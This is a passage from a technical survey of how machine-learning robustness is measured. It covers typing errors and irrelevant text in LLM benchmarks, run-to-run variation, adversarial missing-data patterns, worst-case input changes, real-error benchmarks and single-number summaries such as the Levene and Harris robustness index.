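The pixel shares came from a paper on detecting road defects, and the blur levels were adapted from another study. The Gaussian noise levels were chosen to look about as bad as the other two kinds of damage.

One study trained a ResNet-18 network with nine shares of damaged images, from 0% to 100%, and repeated each setting ten times. It tested the network on clean images and on images that all had the same damage as in training. After training on clean images alone, the network scored about 93% on clean test images, but only about 25% on images with strong black and white noise and 20% on images with strong blur. When 10% to 20% of the training images were damaged, accuracy rose to about 91% on the noisy images and above 80% on the blurred ones.

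Training with strong black and white noise lowered accuracy on clean images by only about one percentage point, while training with moderate or strong blur lowered it more. These curves rise from left to right because the horizontal axis shows the share of noisy training images and the test damage stays fixed. They show the most favorable case for training on damaged images, because the test images had the same type and strength of damage.

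### Typing errors

For large language models, the kind used in chatbots, researchers often measure severity as the share of words with a typing error. The curves they draw differ in how quickly accuracy falls.

Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, put one error each in 5% to 75% of the words in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on many subjects, and averaged the results over five random versions at each level. With errors in 5% of words, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 66.7% to 51.0%, a loss of more than a third of its lead over the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-5-thinking-nano fell from 91.3% to 86.5%. GPT-4o mini fell from 82.1% to 74.9% at the 5% level and to 68.8% at the 75% level, so more than half of its total loss had already occurred at 5%.

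Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026), in *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?*, found the opposite shape. Accuracy stayed flat until about 12% of words had errors. When every word had an error, accuracy on school arithmetic problems was 30 to 40 points lower. The two studies used different questions and mixtures of errors, which may explain the disagreement. Accuracy can also drop steeply at the first step if the damaged questions differ from the originals in some other way, such as formatting. Researchers can check for this by running the clean questions through the program that adds errors, with the error rate set to zero.

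The share of damaged words also does not reflect how badly each word is damaged. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, three errors in each of 20% of the words did about twice as much harm as one error in each of 50%. The share of altered characters was no better. With 15.7% of characters changed, replacing letters caused a loss of 23.8 points, but swapping or doubling letters caused a loss of only 2.4. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Across 18 kinds of change, the share of the original tokens that remained predicted the loss fairly well, with a correlation of 0.79.

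The program that creates the errors matters too. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, compared three sources of errors on a small Gemma model. The table shows its accuracy on arithmetic problems in several languages:

| Words with errors | Random letter changes | Errors from Wikipedia's edit history | Imitation of human typing |
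|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46.9% | 53.3% | 53.8% |
| 40% | 26.0% | 36.2% | 42.7% |
| 70% | 12.0% | 16.4% | 38.8% |

At the highest error level, the same model on the same task scored more than three times as high with imitated human errors as with random ones. The researchers suggest that this is because the models' training text contained realistic errors. Some of the Wikipedia edits also replace a word with one that has a different meaning, so the scores in that column don't reflect typing errors alone.

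Some results don't show a steady decline. *LANTERN* (Kodavali and Singh, 2026) tested 12 small open models with errors in 10%, 30% and 50% of words. Scores fell steadily on MMLU, but on GPQA, a very hard science test, they showed no clear trend and sometimes rose slightly. Small models do little better than guessing on GPQA, so their accuracy has little room to fall. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) tested six models on French text with two levels of typing errors. The heavier level lowered accuracy by 0.9 to 4.0 points, but Gemma-3-27B lost less at that level than at the lighter one. Larger models lost less accuracy than smaller ones, but the quality of their probability estimates was no more robust.

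High accuracy on clean text doesn't guarantee robustness. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compares 41 models on sorting users' requests by purpose. Qwen2-7B had the highest clean accuracy, 71.8%, but typing errors lowered its accuracy by almost nine times as many points as they lowered Qwen2.5-7B's. That ratio comes from one randomly altered version of 500 requests, and such ratios are unstable when the smaller loss is close to zero.

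*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) included two leading commercial models from 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. Typing errors alone lowered Claude's MMLU score by about 2%. Across six multiple-choice tests, the most harmful change to words or spacing lowered Claude's score by an average of 6.5 points and GPT-5's by 9.3 points. These averages use the worst of several changes on each test, so a typical change would lower scores less. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, which probably lowered its scores. Among six open models, a single type of change altered the ranking in 63% of cases.

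The evidence on whether step-by-step reasoning helps is mixed. Hu and colleagues found that randomly replacing letters lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 7.3 points without reasoning and not at all with it. The test had only 164 questions, so 7.3 points is 12 questions. Romanou and colleagues found that reasoning reduced Claude Opus 4.5's average loss only from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

### Irrelevant text and scanning errors

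Another kind of curve plots accuracy against the number of irrelevant statements in a problem. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025), Grok-3-Beta got 43% of solution steps right with one irrelevant statement and 19% with 15, on problems that take five steps. The error rate roughly followed a power law,

error ∝ m^δ,

where m is the number of irrelevant statements and δ is larger for problems with more steps. Grok's errors rose from 57% to 81%, which gives δ ≈ 0.13, so each doubling of the irrelevant text raises the error rate by about 9%. The formula can hold only over a limited range, because it would predict more than 100% errors beyond about 76 statements.

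In *BanglaMATH* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 each lost about 20% of their accuracy on Bengali school problems when two irrelevant statements were added. Each statement contained a number and fitted naturally into the story. The content of irrelevant text can matter more than its quantity. In *Lost in the Noise* (2026), accuracy fell and reasoning grew longer as the irrelevant text became more similar to the question, but longer irrelevant text didn't lengthen the answers. A curve that plots accuracy against the number of irrelevant statements should therefore keep their similarity to the question constant.

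Scanned documents often provide only two points, the raw text and a corrected version, instead of a curve. *Evaluating Robustness of LLMs in Question Answering on Multilingual Noisy OCR Data* (2025) makes this comparison in English, French and German. Exact matches with the reference answer fell the most, by as much as 28% for Mixtral 8×22B. A model gets no credit on this measure if it finds the right passage but copies a scanning error from it.

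### Edits that change the answer

An edit to a question can change the right answer, just as noise in a patient's measurements can. For example, a typo could turn 15 apples into 16. Suresh, Hu, Zhao and their colleagues all left numbers unchanged for this reason. This makes their tests fairer to the models but easier than questions with real typing errors, since people mistype numbers too.

Rewriting a whole question is more likely to change its meaning. Hu and colleagues used a language model to rewrite questions in the style of speech transcripts and of the condensed text that some dictation tools produce. These styles differ in kind rather than in amount of damage, so they have no natural order on a horizontal axis. Casual speech lowered accuracy by 7.4% in relative terms, compared with an average of 3.0% for typing errors. Condensed text lowered it by 24.1%, but a judge model rated only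 73% of the condensed questions as having kept their meaning. Among the questions that had, the loss was 14.9%.

Even this check was imperfect, because the judge was the same model that had done most of the rewriting. The researchers examined 20 casual-speech questions that had passed the check but that a model got wrong only after rewriting, and 3 had changed in meaning. Human reviewers make the check stronger. Romanou and colleagues used both a judge model and three experts, and found that 99.8% of the edits they judged kept all the information needed for the answer.

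### Random variation in the answers

Language models usually choose each token at random from the likely candidates, so they can answer the same question differently each time. If a model gets a question right 70% of the time, the chance that exactly one of two attempts is right is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42%. A researcher who asks the original question once and the damaged version once could mistake this variation for an effect of the damage.

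Always choosing the most likely token doesn't always remove the randomness, because small differences in the order of calculations can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen. Hu and colleagues used this setting and scored the same undamaged questions twice, and 7.5% of the results changed between right and wrong. With 200 questions, that is 15 changes. If changes in either direction are equally likely, the measured accuracy varies by about √15/200, or 1.9 points, even without damage. A 2-point fall in a single run could therefore be chance, as could the small rises and reversals in some of the typing-error curves.

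Romanou and colleagues divided the variation in a model's results into differences between questions and differences between versions of the same question. Differences between versions made up about half of the total for most open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. They ran each version only once, so their estimate includes random variation and is an upper limit on the effect of wording. Asking the unchanged questions several times would show how much of the variation is random, and a researcher could draw that amount as a band around the clean baseline.

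## Do tests with random errors predict what real errors do?

Random errors often do little harm because they largely cancel out, but errors in real data tend to follow patterns. *Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption* examines 398 public census tables with more than 1,100 incomplete columns. For each column, the researchers trained a model to predict from the other columns which values were missing. The F1 score was above 0.9 for 91% of the columns, so the gaps in most columns were far from random.

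Some of those scores may be less impressive than they look, because a model that predicts "missing" for every row also gets an F1 above 0.9 if more than about 82% of the column's values are missing.

### A search for the most harmful pattern

The same paper presents SAVAGE, a program that looks for the errors in the training data that harm a model most. It represents an error as a graph of which columns influence it and a set of conditions that pick out the affected rows. For example, a loan table might lack the repayment record for 95% of the minority applicants whom the lender rejected. The graph would then have arrows from the applicant's group and the outcome of the application to the missing value.

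The user sets limits on what is plausible, such as the largest share of rows that can contain errors. SAVAGE starts with patterns that depend on a single column. For each one, it tries different thresholds and probabilities, damages the training data, retrains the model and measures its performance on clean test data. It keeps the most harmful patterns, adds another column to each, and repeats the process until the harm stops growing or the patterns reach a size limit. The program doesn't need access to the model's internals, so it can test a whole system, including the steps that clean the data.

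The researchers deleted values from the training data for Adult, the census dataset on incomes, and let an automatic cleaning tool deal with the gaps. They compared SAVAGE's pattern with the worst of 100 random corruptions:

| Rows with missing values | Logistic regression, random | Logistic regression, SAVAGE | Neural network, random | Neural network, SAVAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.70 |
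| 30% | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.34 |
| 50% | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.86 | 0.34 |

The scores are AUCs, so values below 0.5 are worse than chance. The curves for random gaps are flat, so they don't show that the same number of non-random gaps can make a model useless. However, the version of Adult in this test had only three columns, and damage to one column may matter less in a wider table.

Missing values can reverse a model's predictions. A version of the small classifier that uses only x₁, with its cut-off halfway between the class averages, has an AUC of 0.921 on clean data. Suppose the training data lack x₁ for every ill patient with a reading above −1, which affects 49% of all rows, and a program deletes the incomplete rows. The remaining ill patients average −1.37, below the healthy patients' average of −1, so the classifier learns that low readings mean illness and its AUC drops to 0.079.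 If the same number of readings were missing at random, a large training set would still give the right cut-off and an AUC of 0.921.

The researchers also repeated a test from Shades-of-Null, the suite of missing-data experiments, on its diabetes data. SAVAGE's pattern removed values for people who had diabetes, no diabetic relatives and at most two pregnancies. F1 was 0.95 with clean data. When 30% of rows had errors, it fell to 0.87 under the original hand-made pattern and to 0.36 under SAVAGE's. When 10% of rows had errors, the scores were 0.88 and 0.81.

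Systematic gaps can also make a model's uncertainty estimates wrong. Conformal prediction gives a range instead of a single number and guarantees how often the range contains the true value. In its standard form, it sets some rows aside, measures the model's errors on them and makes the ranges wide enough to cover, say, 95% of those errors. The guarantee fails if the rows set aside differ systematically from the cases the model is later used on.

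On a dataset about the severity of diabetes, SAVAGE removed about a fifth to a quarter of the values in one training column:

| Method | Target | Coverage, clean data | Coverage, with gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95% | 96.2% | 91.7% |
| Designed for missing values | 95% | 95.0% | 89.0% |
| Standard | 80% | 80.0% | 70.8% |
| Designed for missing values | 80% | 81.6% | 73.5% |

The second method did no better overall because it assumes that gaps don't depend on the value to be predicted, and SAVAGE's gaps did.

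### How likely is the worst pattern?

These results show how much harm a pattern can do, but not how often such patterns occur. Suppose a pattern lowers AUC from 0.85 to 0.58. The average loss is 0.0027 if the pattern occurs in one dataset out of 100, and 0.135 if it occurs in half of them.

Most patterns are much less harmful than the ones SAVAGE reports. Of 5,619 candidate patterns, 87% lowered AUC by less than 0.08. Only 16 lowered it by 0.24 or more, and all 16 depended on the label. In another test on Adult, with mean imputation and errors in up to half of the rows, the worst of 100 randomly chosen patterns gave an AUC of 0.80, while the search found one that gave 0.39.

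How realistic the search is therefore depends largely on whether real gaps are linked to the label. Whether a blood test is missing can't depend on a diagnosis nobody has made yet, but both can depend on how ill the patient is. The researchers also mention loan data that lack repayment histories for the people most likely to default. They use "adversarial" to mean the most harmful pattern within the user's limits, not an extreme or rare one, so the result is only as realistic as those limits.

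The search can also miss patterns, since it explores only the most promising ones. The harm it finds is therefore a lower limit on the worst case, and a model that performs well on every pattern SAVAGE tests may still fail on another.

### Systematic errors unrelated to the label

Errors that follow a pattern don't always do much more harm than random ones. *QuAIL* (Sabella, Archetti and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds on 50 datasets, with roughly 10% of the cells in the training data damaged and the labels and test data left clean.

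In the random version, they added noise to numbers, replaced categories with random ones and blanked out some cells. In the systematic version, larger numbers got more noise, extreme values and rare categories were more likely to go missing, and each category was usually confused with the same wrong one. An error in one column could also spread to others in the same row. A simple neural network had these average scores, which leave out the most extreme datasets:

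| Task | Clean | Random errors | Systematic errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification (F1) | 0.788 | 0.760 | 0.749 |
| Predicting a number (R²) | 0.685 | 0.597 | 0.566 |

The systematic errors lowered F1 by only 0.011 more than the random ones did, and R² by only 0.031 more. Even this difference may be due entirely to stronger noise rather than to the pattern of the errors. The noise in the systematic version had a standard deviation about 1.8 times as large as in the random version for the lowest values in a column, and 7 times as large for the highest. More than half of the fall in R² from clean data to random errors comes from a single dataset on bike rentals, where R² dropped from 0.93 to 0.27.

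Wrong labels within one subgroup, described earlier, lowered a neural network's AUC nearly as much as four to six times as many random ones. These experiments suggest that tests with random errors are most misleading when real errors are linked to the label, and less so when they depend only on the features.

### Worst-case changes to the inputs

Random and worst-case damage also differ at test time. The worst-case robustness curve of Göpfert and colleagues gives the probability that a small change to the features can produce a wrong answer:

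error(ε) = probability that some x′ within distance ε of x has f(x′) ≠ y.

The curve depends on how the researcher measures distance. The ℓ₁ norm adds up the sizes of the changes in all features, the ℓ₂ norm is the straight-line distance, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change in any one feature. The small classifier calls the patient with readings of 1.3 and −0.4 ill because the sum is 0.9. An attacker has to lower the sum by 0.9 to reverse the prediction, and can do so by lowering each reading by 0.45. The size of this change is 0.9 in the ℓ₁ norm, 0.64 in the ℓ₂ norm and 0.45 in the ℓ∞ norm.

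For every patient, an ℓ₁ limit of ε has the same effect as an ℓ₂ limit of ε/√2 or an ℓ∞ limit of ε/2. The small classifier's worst-case accuracy in the ℓ₂ norm is Φ(√2 − ε). At ε = 1, accuracy is 76.0% for ℓ₁, 66.1% for ℓ₂ and 50% for ℓ∞, but the three curves differ only in their horizontal scale. Göpfert and colleagues proved that this is true of all linear classifiers.

When a classifier's boundary is curved, stretching the axis doesn't always make the curves for different norms match. The paper's counterexample uses the parabola x₂ = x₁² as the boundary and places every case at an ℓ₂ distance of exactly 1 from it. The ℓ₂ curve therefore jumps from no errors to 100% errors at ε = 1. The ℓ₁ and ℓ∞ curves rise in steps, because the cases lie at different distances in those norms. A case at (0, −1), directly below the lowest point of the parabola, is at a distance of 1 in all three norms.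 A case at about (1.21, −0.46) is at a distance of 1.41 in ℓ₁ but only 0.71 in ℓ∞, so no stretching of the axis can make the curves match.

A researcher who tests such a model under one norm therefore can't work out the exact curve for another. But the ℓ∞ curve gives an upper limit on the errors under the other two norms at the same ε, because ℓ∞ permits every change that they permit.

### Random and worst directions

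Worst-case changes do far more harm than random ones when a model has many inputs. Take a linear model with 784 inputs, as for an image of 28 by 28 pixels. Its score is the sum of the inputs multiplied by their weights, w. A change of ℓ₂ length ε moves the score by

ε × (length of w) × cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the change and the weights. The worst change points straight along the weights, so cos θ is 1 or −1. For a random direction, cos θ is usually close to zero. The squared cosines of the angles between a direction and 784 perpendicular axes add up to 1, and a random direction favors none of the axes, so the average of cos² θ is 1/784. The typical size of cos θ is the square root of this, or 1/28.

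A random change thus typically moves the score 28 times less than the worst change of the same length. Suppose an image is a distance of 1 from the boundary. The worst change of length 1 reaches the boundary, but a random change of length 28 crosses it only about 16% of the time. The factor is the square root of the number of inputs, so it is only 3.2 for a table with ten features and 1.4 for the small classifier.

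Real faults can fall between these extremes. Each change in this table has a typical ℓ₂ length of √2:

| Change to both of a patient's readings | Accuracy of the small classifier |
|---|---|
| Independent random errors with standard deviation 1 | 84.1% |
| An instrument adds 1 to every reading | 74.9% |
| The worst change for each patient | 50.0% |

Adding 1 to every reading is the worst possible change of that size for healthy patients, because it moves them straight toward the boundary. It moves ill patients away from the boundary, so overall accuracy falls by less than in the worst case. A test with random errors would miss most of the loss of accuracy from this fault, and a worst-case test would overstate it.

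### Benchmarks with real errors

Another approach is to use data that already contain errors. For *CleanML*, Li, Rao and colleagues (2019) collected 14 such datasets because they thought simulated errors might exaggerate or understate the effects of cleaning. The only injected errors in CleanML are some of its wrong labels, although the SAVAGE paper lists it among the benchmarks that inject simplistic faults.

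Li and colleagues compared results before and after cleaning for seven types of model. They used 20 random splits of the data for each test and corrected for the large number of tests. For missing values, they compared deleting incomplete rows to filling in the gaps.

| Error | Cleaning helped | No significant difference | Cleaning did harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing values | 49% | 27% | 24% |
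| Wrong labels | 47% | 38% | 15% |
| Outliers | 31% | 61% | 8% |
| Several names for one thing | 12% | 88% | 0% |
| Duplicates | 11% | 67% | 22% |

These figures measure the benefit of imperfect cleaning, not the full harm from the errors, because the researchers had no correct version of most datasets and their tools sometimes removed good data. Results also varied between datasets with the same kind of error. Filling in missing values beat deleting incomplete records in 86% of tests on a census dataset but in only 6% on Airbnb data.

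The wrong labels allow a small but direct comparison of real and artificial errors. Only one dataset, about clothing, had real wrong labels, so the researchers took four other datasets and flipped 5% of the labels, either in all classes or in just one. An automatic cleaning tool did harm in 9 of 14 tests (64%) on the clothing data, but in at most 29% of tests on any of the artificially damaged versions, so a team that had tested it only on random flips would have been too optimistic. Correcting the clothing labels by hand worked better than using the tool, which seems to have struggled with errors that a person could fix.

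The table also makes label cleaning look more useful for training than it was. Cleaning the test labels, which changes the scoring but not the model, raised the score in 75% of tests. Cleaning the training labels raised it in only 19%.

Real errors with known corrections are hard to find. In *REIN*, Abdelaal, Hammacher and Schöning (2023) evaluated 38 methods for detecting or repairing errors on 14 datasets. They found only two datasets with real errors that met their requirements, one about beers and one about citations, so they added artificial errors to the rest. Errors in the features harmed classification less than they harmed clustering or regression, consistent with the larger losses for regression in *QuAIL*. Because most of REIN's errors were artificial, this agreement doesn't show that real errors behave the same way.

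Abdelaal and colleagues injected many of these errors with BART, a tool that damages tables according to fixed rules. In *Towards Practical Benchmarking of Data Cleaning Techniques*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how closely such errors resemble real ones. In a table of films, BART might change "Forrest Gump" to "Forrest GumX", a mistake that few people would make. The 2025 paper's own generator, a language model trained on real errors, might replace the title with another film's or change a running time from 142 minutes to 521.

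One of their measures compares how errors are spread across columns. For each column, it divides the smaller share of errors by the larger. If a column contains 30% of the real errors and 60% of the artificial ones, it scores 50%. The average over all columns would be 100% for a perfect match:

| Data | BART | Generator trained on real errors |
|---|---|---|
| Flights | 34.7% | 82.3% |
| Beers | 16.0% | 40.4% |

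The generator had an advantage because its training data included other parts of these two tables. Liu and colleagues also found that error-detection programs scored about the same on the generated errors as on real ones. They didn't test whether the more realistic errors change a prediction model's robustness curve.

### New photographs and real weather

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) reports tests of 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions, some with artificially damaged images and others with natural differences between photographs. One natural test used ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs from an earlier project to reproduce the original test set. Nearly all models did worse on it than on the original, although people do about equally well on both.

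Models with higher accuracy on the original photographs also tended to do better on the new ones. To separate this effect from robustness, Taori and colleagues defined

effective robustness = accuracy on new data − accuracy expected from the original score.

The expected accuracy is an estimate based on 78 models with no special training for robustness. If models that score 80% on the original set usually score 69% on the new one, a model that scores 80% on the original set and 71% on the new one has an effective robustness of 2 percentage points.

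Effective robustness to artificial corruptions such as noise, blur and fog correlated only weakly (0.24) with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. For worst-case pixel changes, the correlation was −0.05. These correlations may be weak partly because the models differed so little, since even the best of the accurate models gained only about 2 points on ImageNetV2. Training on much larger and more varied datasets was the only approach that helped on several natural tests, and it didn't always work.

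There were exceptions. Models trained to withstand worst-case changes had more effective robustness to small differences between neighboring video frames, by 6.7 and 4.9 points on two datasets. But they were less accurate to begin with, and on the difficult frames they were usually no more accurate than ordinary models. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects, training with artificial image changes raised effective robustness by 11.2 points. Taori and colleagues also note that their main result concerns an average over many corruptions, and that robustness to some individual corruptions, such as brightness and blur, better predicted robustness to natural changes.

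ImageNetV2 doesn't contain fog or snow in particular, so it can't show whether artificial weather predicts the effects of real weather. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, tested this with models that label every pixel of a street scene as road, car, person and so on. They trained the models on ordinary street scenes, then compared their scores on artificially damaged images with their scores on real photographs taken in bad conditions:

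| Artificial damage | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 kinds | All conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Artificial snow predicted performance in real snow well, but artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did. The name of a corruption is therefore weak evidence of which real condition it imitates.

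The overall correlation is much higher than the 0.24 on ImageNetV2, but the two figures measure different things. Agnihotri and colleagues compared raw scores, and a generally better model tends to score higher on both tests. Suppose the models' clean scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, and artificial and real damage each add unrelated variation with a standard deviation of 3 points. The correlation between the two damaged scores would still be 25/(25 + 9), or 0.74, even though robustness to one is unrelated to robustness to the other. A high raw correlation is useful for choosing among existing models, since the one that does best in artificial snow will probably do well in real snow. To find out whether a new training method will help in real snow, a researcher has to remove the effect of clean accuracy, as Taori and colleagues did, or test the method on real photographs.

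## Can a whole curve be reduced to one number?

A single number makes it easy to rank many models in a table, and researchers have tried many such numbers besides effective robustness. The order of the same two curves often depends on which number is used.

Suppose that severity runs from 0 to 1 and that accuracy falls in a straight line, from 95% to 85% for Model 1 and from 80% to 76% for Model 2:

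| Measure | Formula | Model 1 | Model 2 | Looks more robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute drop | A(0) − A(1) | 10 points | 4 points | Model 2 |
| Relative drop | 1 − A(1)/A(0) | 10.5% | 5.0% | Model 2 |
| Slope | Change in accuracy per unit of severity | −10 points | −4 points | Model 2 |
| Error ratio | (1 − A(1))/(1 − A(0)) | 3.0 | 1.2 | Model 2 |
| Area under the curve | ∫ A(s) ds, from 0 to 1 | 0.90 | 0.78 | Model 1 |
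| Area divided by clean accuracy | ∫ A(s) ds / A(0) | 0.947 | 0.975 | Model 2 |
| Limit | Severity at which accuracy falls below 78% | Never | 0.5 | Model 1 |

Model 1 is the better choice because it is at least 9 points more accurate than Model 2 at every severity. Model 2 still scores better on five of the seven measures, because those five measure how much performance changes. The other two, the area and the limit, measure how good performance is.

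The choice of measure doesn't always matter. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) reports similar trends for several measures of how models respond to reworded inputs.

### Drops and ratios

Many benchmarks use the relative drop or its complement, A(s)/A(0). *BRUCE* (2026), which tests models that reason about scientific images, includes the relative drop in a composite index.

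Dividing by the clean score adjusts for the starting point, but which model then looks more robust can depend on whether a researcher counts right answers or wrong ones. Suppose one model falls from 90% to 80% and another from 60% to 50%. The first keeps 89% of its accuracy and the second keeps 83%, so the first looks more robust. Counting errors reverses the ranking, because the first model's errors double while the second's grow by a quarter. *CHAOS* (2025), a benchmark for models that read charts, uses a formula designed to give the lower score to the model with lower clean accuracy when two models lose the same number of points.

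A measure divided by A(0) can still be related to accuracy. *Robust Onion* (2026), a study of object detectors, reports a linear relationship between A(s)/A(0) and absolute performance, although it also calls the ratio "independent of absolute performance". More accurate detectors tended to keep a larger share of their accuracy.

The relative drop also ignores the chance level. With two equally common classes, a model that falls from 95% to 50% has a relative drop of 47%, and one that falls from 55% to 50% has a drop of 9%, but both have lost everything they gained from their inputs. This formula gives 100% for both:

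share of the lead over chance lost = (A(0) − A(s))/(A(0) − chance).

Noise with s = 2 in x₁ lowers the small classifier's accuracy from 92.1% to 79.3%. That is a relative drop of 13.9%, but the classifier loses 30.4% of its lead over chance (50%). The second measure is unstable for weak models. If accuracy on clean data is 52%, an error of 1 point in the accuracy on degraded data changes the share of the lead lost by 50 percentage points.

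*Can't Find Waldo* (2026), which tests how image resolution affects models that answer questions about pictures, removes the effect of baseline accuracy in another way. It calculates the area under the curve only from questions that the model answered correctly at the original resolution, so every curve starts at 100%. This leaves out any questions that the model gets right only at lower resolutions. It can also make a model that guessed luckily look fragile. A model that guesses at random each time on four-choice questions would average 25% accuracy at every resolution, but on the questions it first got right, its accuracy would drop from 100% to about 25%.

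### Areas and limits

The area under a curve, divided by the range of severities, is the average accuracy over that range, so it depends on the highest severity the researcher includes. The rule trained with noise in x₁ is less accurate than the small classifier on clean data but tolerates that noise better. If the noise runs from 0 to 1, the small classifier has the higher average, 90.5% against 87.9%. If it runs from 0 to 4, the rule trained with noise does, 85.9% against 80.0%.

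*Adversarial Explanations for Understanding Image Classification Decisions and Improved Neural Network Robustness* (2019) reduces the curve to the area between it and the chance level. One image classifier had a clean accuracy of 68.4% and an area of 0.0197. Another had a clean accuracy of 90.9% but an area of only 0.0124, because its accuracy fell to chance under worst-case changes less than half as large as those needed for the first.

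McCoppin, Dawson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance*, argue that performance below a useful minimum shouldn't count. If D is the severity at which accuracy first drops below this minimum, their measure is

expected viable performance = ∫ A(s) ds, from 0 to D.

The choice of minimum accuracy can change which classifier ranks higher. If the curves of the two image classifiers were straight lines, a minimum of 50% would give a score of 0.013 to the one that is less accurate on clean images and 0.011 to the other. With a minimum of 70%, the less accurate one would score 0, because it falls short even on clean images, and the other would score 0.006.

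A simpler measure is D, the severity at which performance crosses the limit. D has a direct practical meaning but is imprecise if the curve is shallow. The small classifier drops below 80% at s = 1.9, where it loses about 8 points per unit of noise, so an error of 1 point in the measured accuracy moves the crossing by about 0.13. On a curve that loses 1 point per unit, the same error would move the crossing by 1 unit.

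A single slope hides bends in the curve. The small classifier loses 2.5 points of accuracy per unit of noise between s = 0 and s = 0.5, but 8.3 points per unit between s = 1 and s = 2.

### The robustness index

Levene and Harris built a more elaborate summary for neural networks. They add random noise to the test inputs many times and calculate the mean squared error each time. Their bound θ is the smallest value for which

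probability that the error is at most θ ≥ 95%.

This bound depends partly on the size of the test set. If noise causes nearly all of the error, and the errors are independent and normal with mean 0, θ is about 45% above the average error with 31 test rows but only 7% above it with 1,000.

Levene and Harris divide θ by the clean error and fit the resulting curve with the Gompertz function,

f(s) = d + (a − d) × exp(−exp(−b(s − c))),

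where d is the floor, a is the ceiling, c is the noise level at which the curve rises fastest, and b controls how quickly it rises. The fit was very good on all five datasets, with R² above 0.99.

Levene and Harris also mark a knee, the point of sharpest bend before c. The knee isn't a reliable safety limit, although the error is supposed to grow slowly below it. For the handwritten digits of MNIST, with noise in every pixel, the bound at the knee is already 2.8 times the clean error. For a dataset on cancer deaths, it is 17.6 times. With noise in all features, the breast cancer data have a knee at zero noise, although the bound doesn't double until the noise reaches 0.30 standard deviations. Levene and Harris recommend the doubling point as the limit for the two datasets in which the network predicts a number, and the knee for the three classification datasets.

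To compare datasets, they rescale each fitted curve to run from 0 at its floor to 1 at its ceiling:

g(s) = (f(s) − d)/(a − d) = exp(−exp(−b(s − c))).

When two datasets are compared, each one's score is the share of the noise range from 0 to 1 in which its rescaled curve is below the other's. The curves for heart disease and breast cancer, for example, cross at a noise level of 0.33. Heart disease has the lower curve before that point and breast cancer after it, so heart disease scores 0.33 and breast cancer 0.67. A dataset's robustness index is its average score over its four comparisons.

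| Dataset | Noise at which the bound doubles | Bound at noise 1, relative to clean error | Rescaled curve at noise 1 | Robustness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer deaths | 0.055 | 94 | 0.39 | 0.99 |
| Flu vaccination | 0.073 | 52 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Breast cancer | 0.30 | 5.2 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| Heart disease | Not reached | 1.9 | 0.78 | 0.28 |
| MNIST | 0.15 | 29 | 0.94 | 0.17 |

The index ranks the cancer deaths dataset as the most robust, although that dataset's error bound doubles at the lowest noise level and rises the most. Its only input is the calendar year, from 1990 to 2020, so noise of 0.055 standard deviations amounts to about half a year. Heart disease ranks fourth, although its bound never doubles in the tested range.

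### Why the index reverses the order

The rescaling causes the reversal because it removes each curve's height. A curve that rises from 1 to 2 and a curve of the same shape that rises from 1 to 101 have the same b and c, and therefore the same index.

The fitted ceiling for cancer deaths is 242 times the clean error, but the curve reaches only 94 times the clean error at the highest noise level. That is 39% of its fitted rise, so the rescaled curve stays low and the dataset looks robust. The fitted ceiling for heart disease is only 2.2 times the clean error. The curve covers 78% of that small rise, so the dataset looks fragile.

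The rescaling makes more sense for the three classification datasets. Levene and Harris measure error on these datasets with a version of the Brier score, which is half the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer. A model that assigns every class the same probability scores 0.25 with two classes and 0.45 with ten. The fitted ceilings are similar, at 0.23 for heart disease, 0.20 for breast cancer and 0.43 for MNIST, so the rescaled curve shows roughly how much of its advantage over chance the network has lost. Calculated directly at noise 1, that share is 37% for breast cancer, 69% for heart disease and 89% for MNIST, the same ranking as in the index.

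The other two datasets have no such ceiling, because the squared error of a predicted number can grow without limit. They also provide weak evidence about robustness. Each has 31 rows, and the researchers tested the networks on the same rows they had used for training. Testing this way usually makes the clean error too low and thus the ratios too high. The fitted curve for cancer deaths starts at 1.25 instead of 1, so its exact doubling point is uncertain. Levene and Harris describe these two datasets as a proof of concept.

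### The effect of a poor baseline

The heart disease network shows how dividing by the clean error can favor a less accurate model. Its error on clean data is 0.106. The breast cancer network's error bound reaches about the same value, 0.105, only at the highest noise level, where the heart disease network's bound is 0.205. But at that level the breast cancer network's bound is 5.2 times its clean error, while the heart disease network's is only 1.9 times. Because this error measure can't exceed 1, the ratio for heart disease can't exceed 9.4, while the ratio for MNIST could reach 73. Levene and Harris themselves warn that robustness isn't informative when the baseline is inadequate.

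In *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026) found the same problem with models that predict future sensor readings. They simulated eight kinds of fault, such as drift and stuck sensors. For each fault, they averaged a model's squared error over all severities and divided it by the model's error on clean data. The model's score is its ratio for the most harmful fault.

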